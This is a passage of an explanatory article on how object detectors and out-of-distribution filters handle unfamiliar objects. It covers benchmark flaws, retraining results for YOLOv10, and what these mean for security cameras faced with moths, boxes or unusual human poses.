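He and colleagues also trained a detector on unfamiliar objects, but to make it ignore them. They first checked the test images that earlier studies had used. One set of 1,852 pictures was supposed to contain no known objects, but a detector trained on more than 500 categories found 220 known objects in 104 of the pictures. These made up about 13% of everything the tested detectors reported, so a correct report of a car could count as a false detection. Removing the affected pictures lowered the measured share of errors that got past the filter by 5.6 to 9.9 percentage points.

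Some of the benchmark's images of known objects also contained unlabelled camels or penguins. If a filter rejected a camel that the detector had mistaken for a known animal, the benchmark counted the rejection as a mistake. Researchers who used these images to set the filter's cutoff would make it too lenient.

He and colleagues then built two cleaner test sets of about 1,000 pictures each, one with objects similar to the known classes and one with more distant objects or plain background. For training, they had a language model suggest categories that resembled the known ones, and collected about 2,000 pictures. They retrained YOLOv10 with these pictures as background, much as Intel's engineers had done with poles. The table shows the number of false detections before and after retraining, with and without a KNN filter.

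| Original training data | Test objects | Original detector | With filter | After retraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | Similar | 708 | 297 | 145 | 78 |
| Street scenes | Distant | 641 | 290 | 136 | 83 |
| Everyday photographs | Similar | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |
| Everyday photographs | Distant | 431 | 176 | 140 | 87 |

In street scenes, combining retraining with the filter removed 88% of the false detections. Retraining lowered average precision on known objects by about one point. The filter's usual cutoff also discards 5% of the detections on ordinary images, most of which are correct. The totals combine all classes, so they don't show how many of the false detections were labelled as people.

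Unusual members of a known class are especially likely to fall within that 5%. The filter rated some birds with rare shapes or colours as less familiar than most of the truly unknown objects. A filter might likewise discard a correct detection of someone crawling or somersaulting.

### Moths, boxes and somersaults

Either kind of training could stop a camera from calling a moth a person. A detector trained like He and colleagues' would treat the moth as background, and one trained like Ilyas and colleagues' would label it "unknown". These studies did not test moths, and the list of 90 objects contains no insects. The experiment with omitted objects suggests that a detector can recognise some unknown objects it never trained on, but those objects appeared in ordinary road scenes, not as overexposed streaks in infrared video. A camera maker would probably need to add such streaks to the training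 images.

Training a detector to treat boxes as background would make it even less likely to react to a person inside a cardboard box. The detectors trained by Ilyas and colleagues learned to report cardboard as unknown, so they might mark the box as an unknown object. This helps only if the system then checks unknown objects more closely, perhaps by zooming in or sending a guard, rather than discarding them as harmless. A filter such as the energy score can't help unless the detector has first reported something there.

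These detectors might also label a somersaulting person "unknown", which would be better than missing the person but worse than labelling them "person". The Marine behind the fir tree is harder to detect this way, because a tree looks strange only when it moves, and these detectors process single images.

An opponent could also attack the filter itself, though this requires more technical skill than hiding in a box. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe how small, calculated changes to an image can make the filter treat an unfamiliar object as familiar, or a familiar one as unknown.

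A home camera that sent an alert for every unknown object would replace "person" alerts for moths with "unknown" alerts. If it waited briefly first, as for "person" alerts, and only reported objects moving along the ground, it would ignore most moths but still report a box crossing the garden. It would also report a dog or a windblown bag, unless the detector had a separate label for them.
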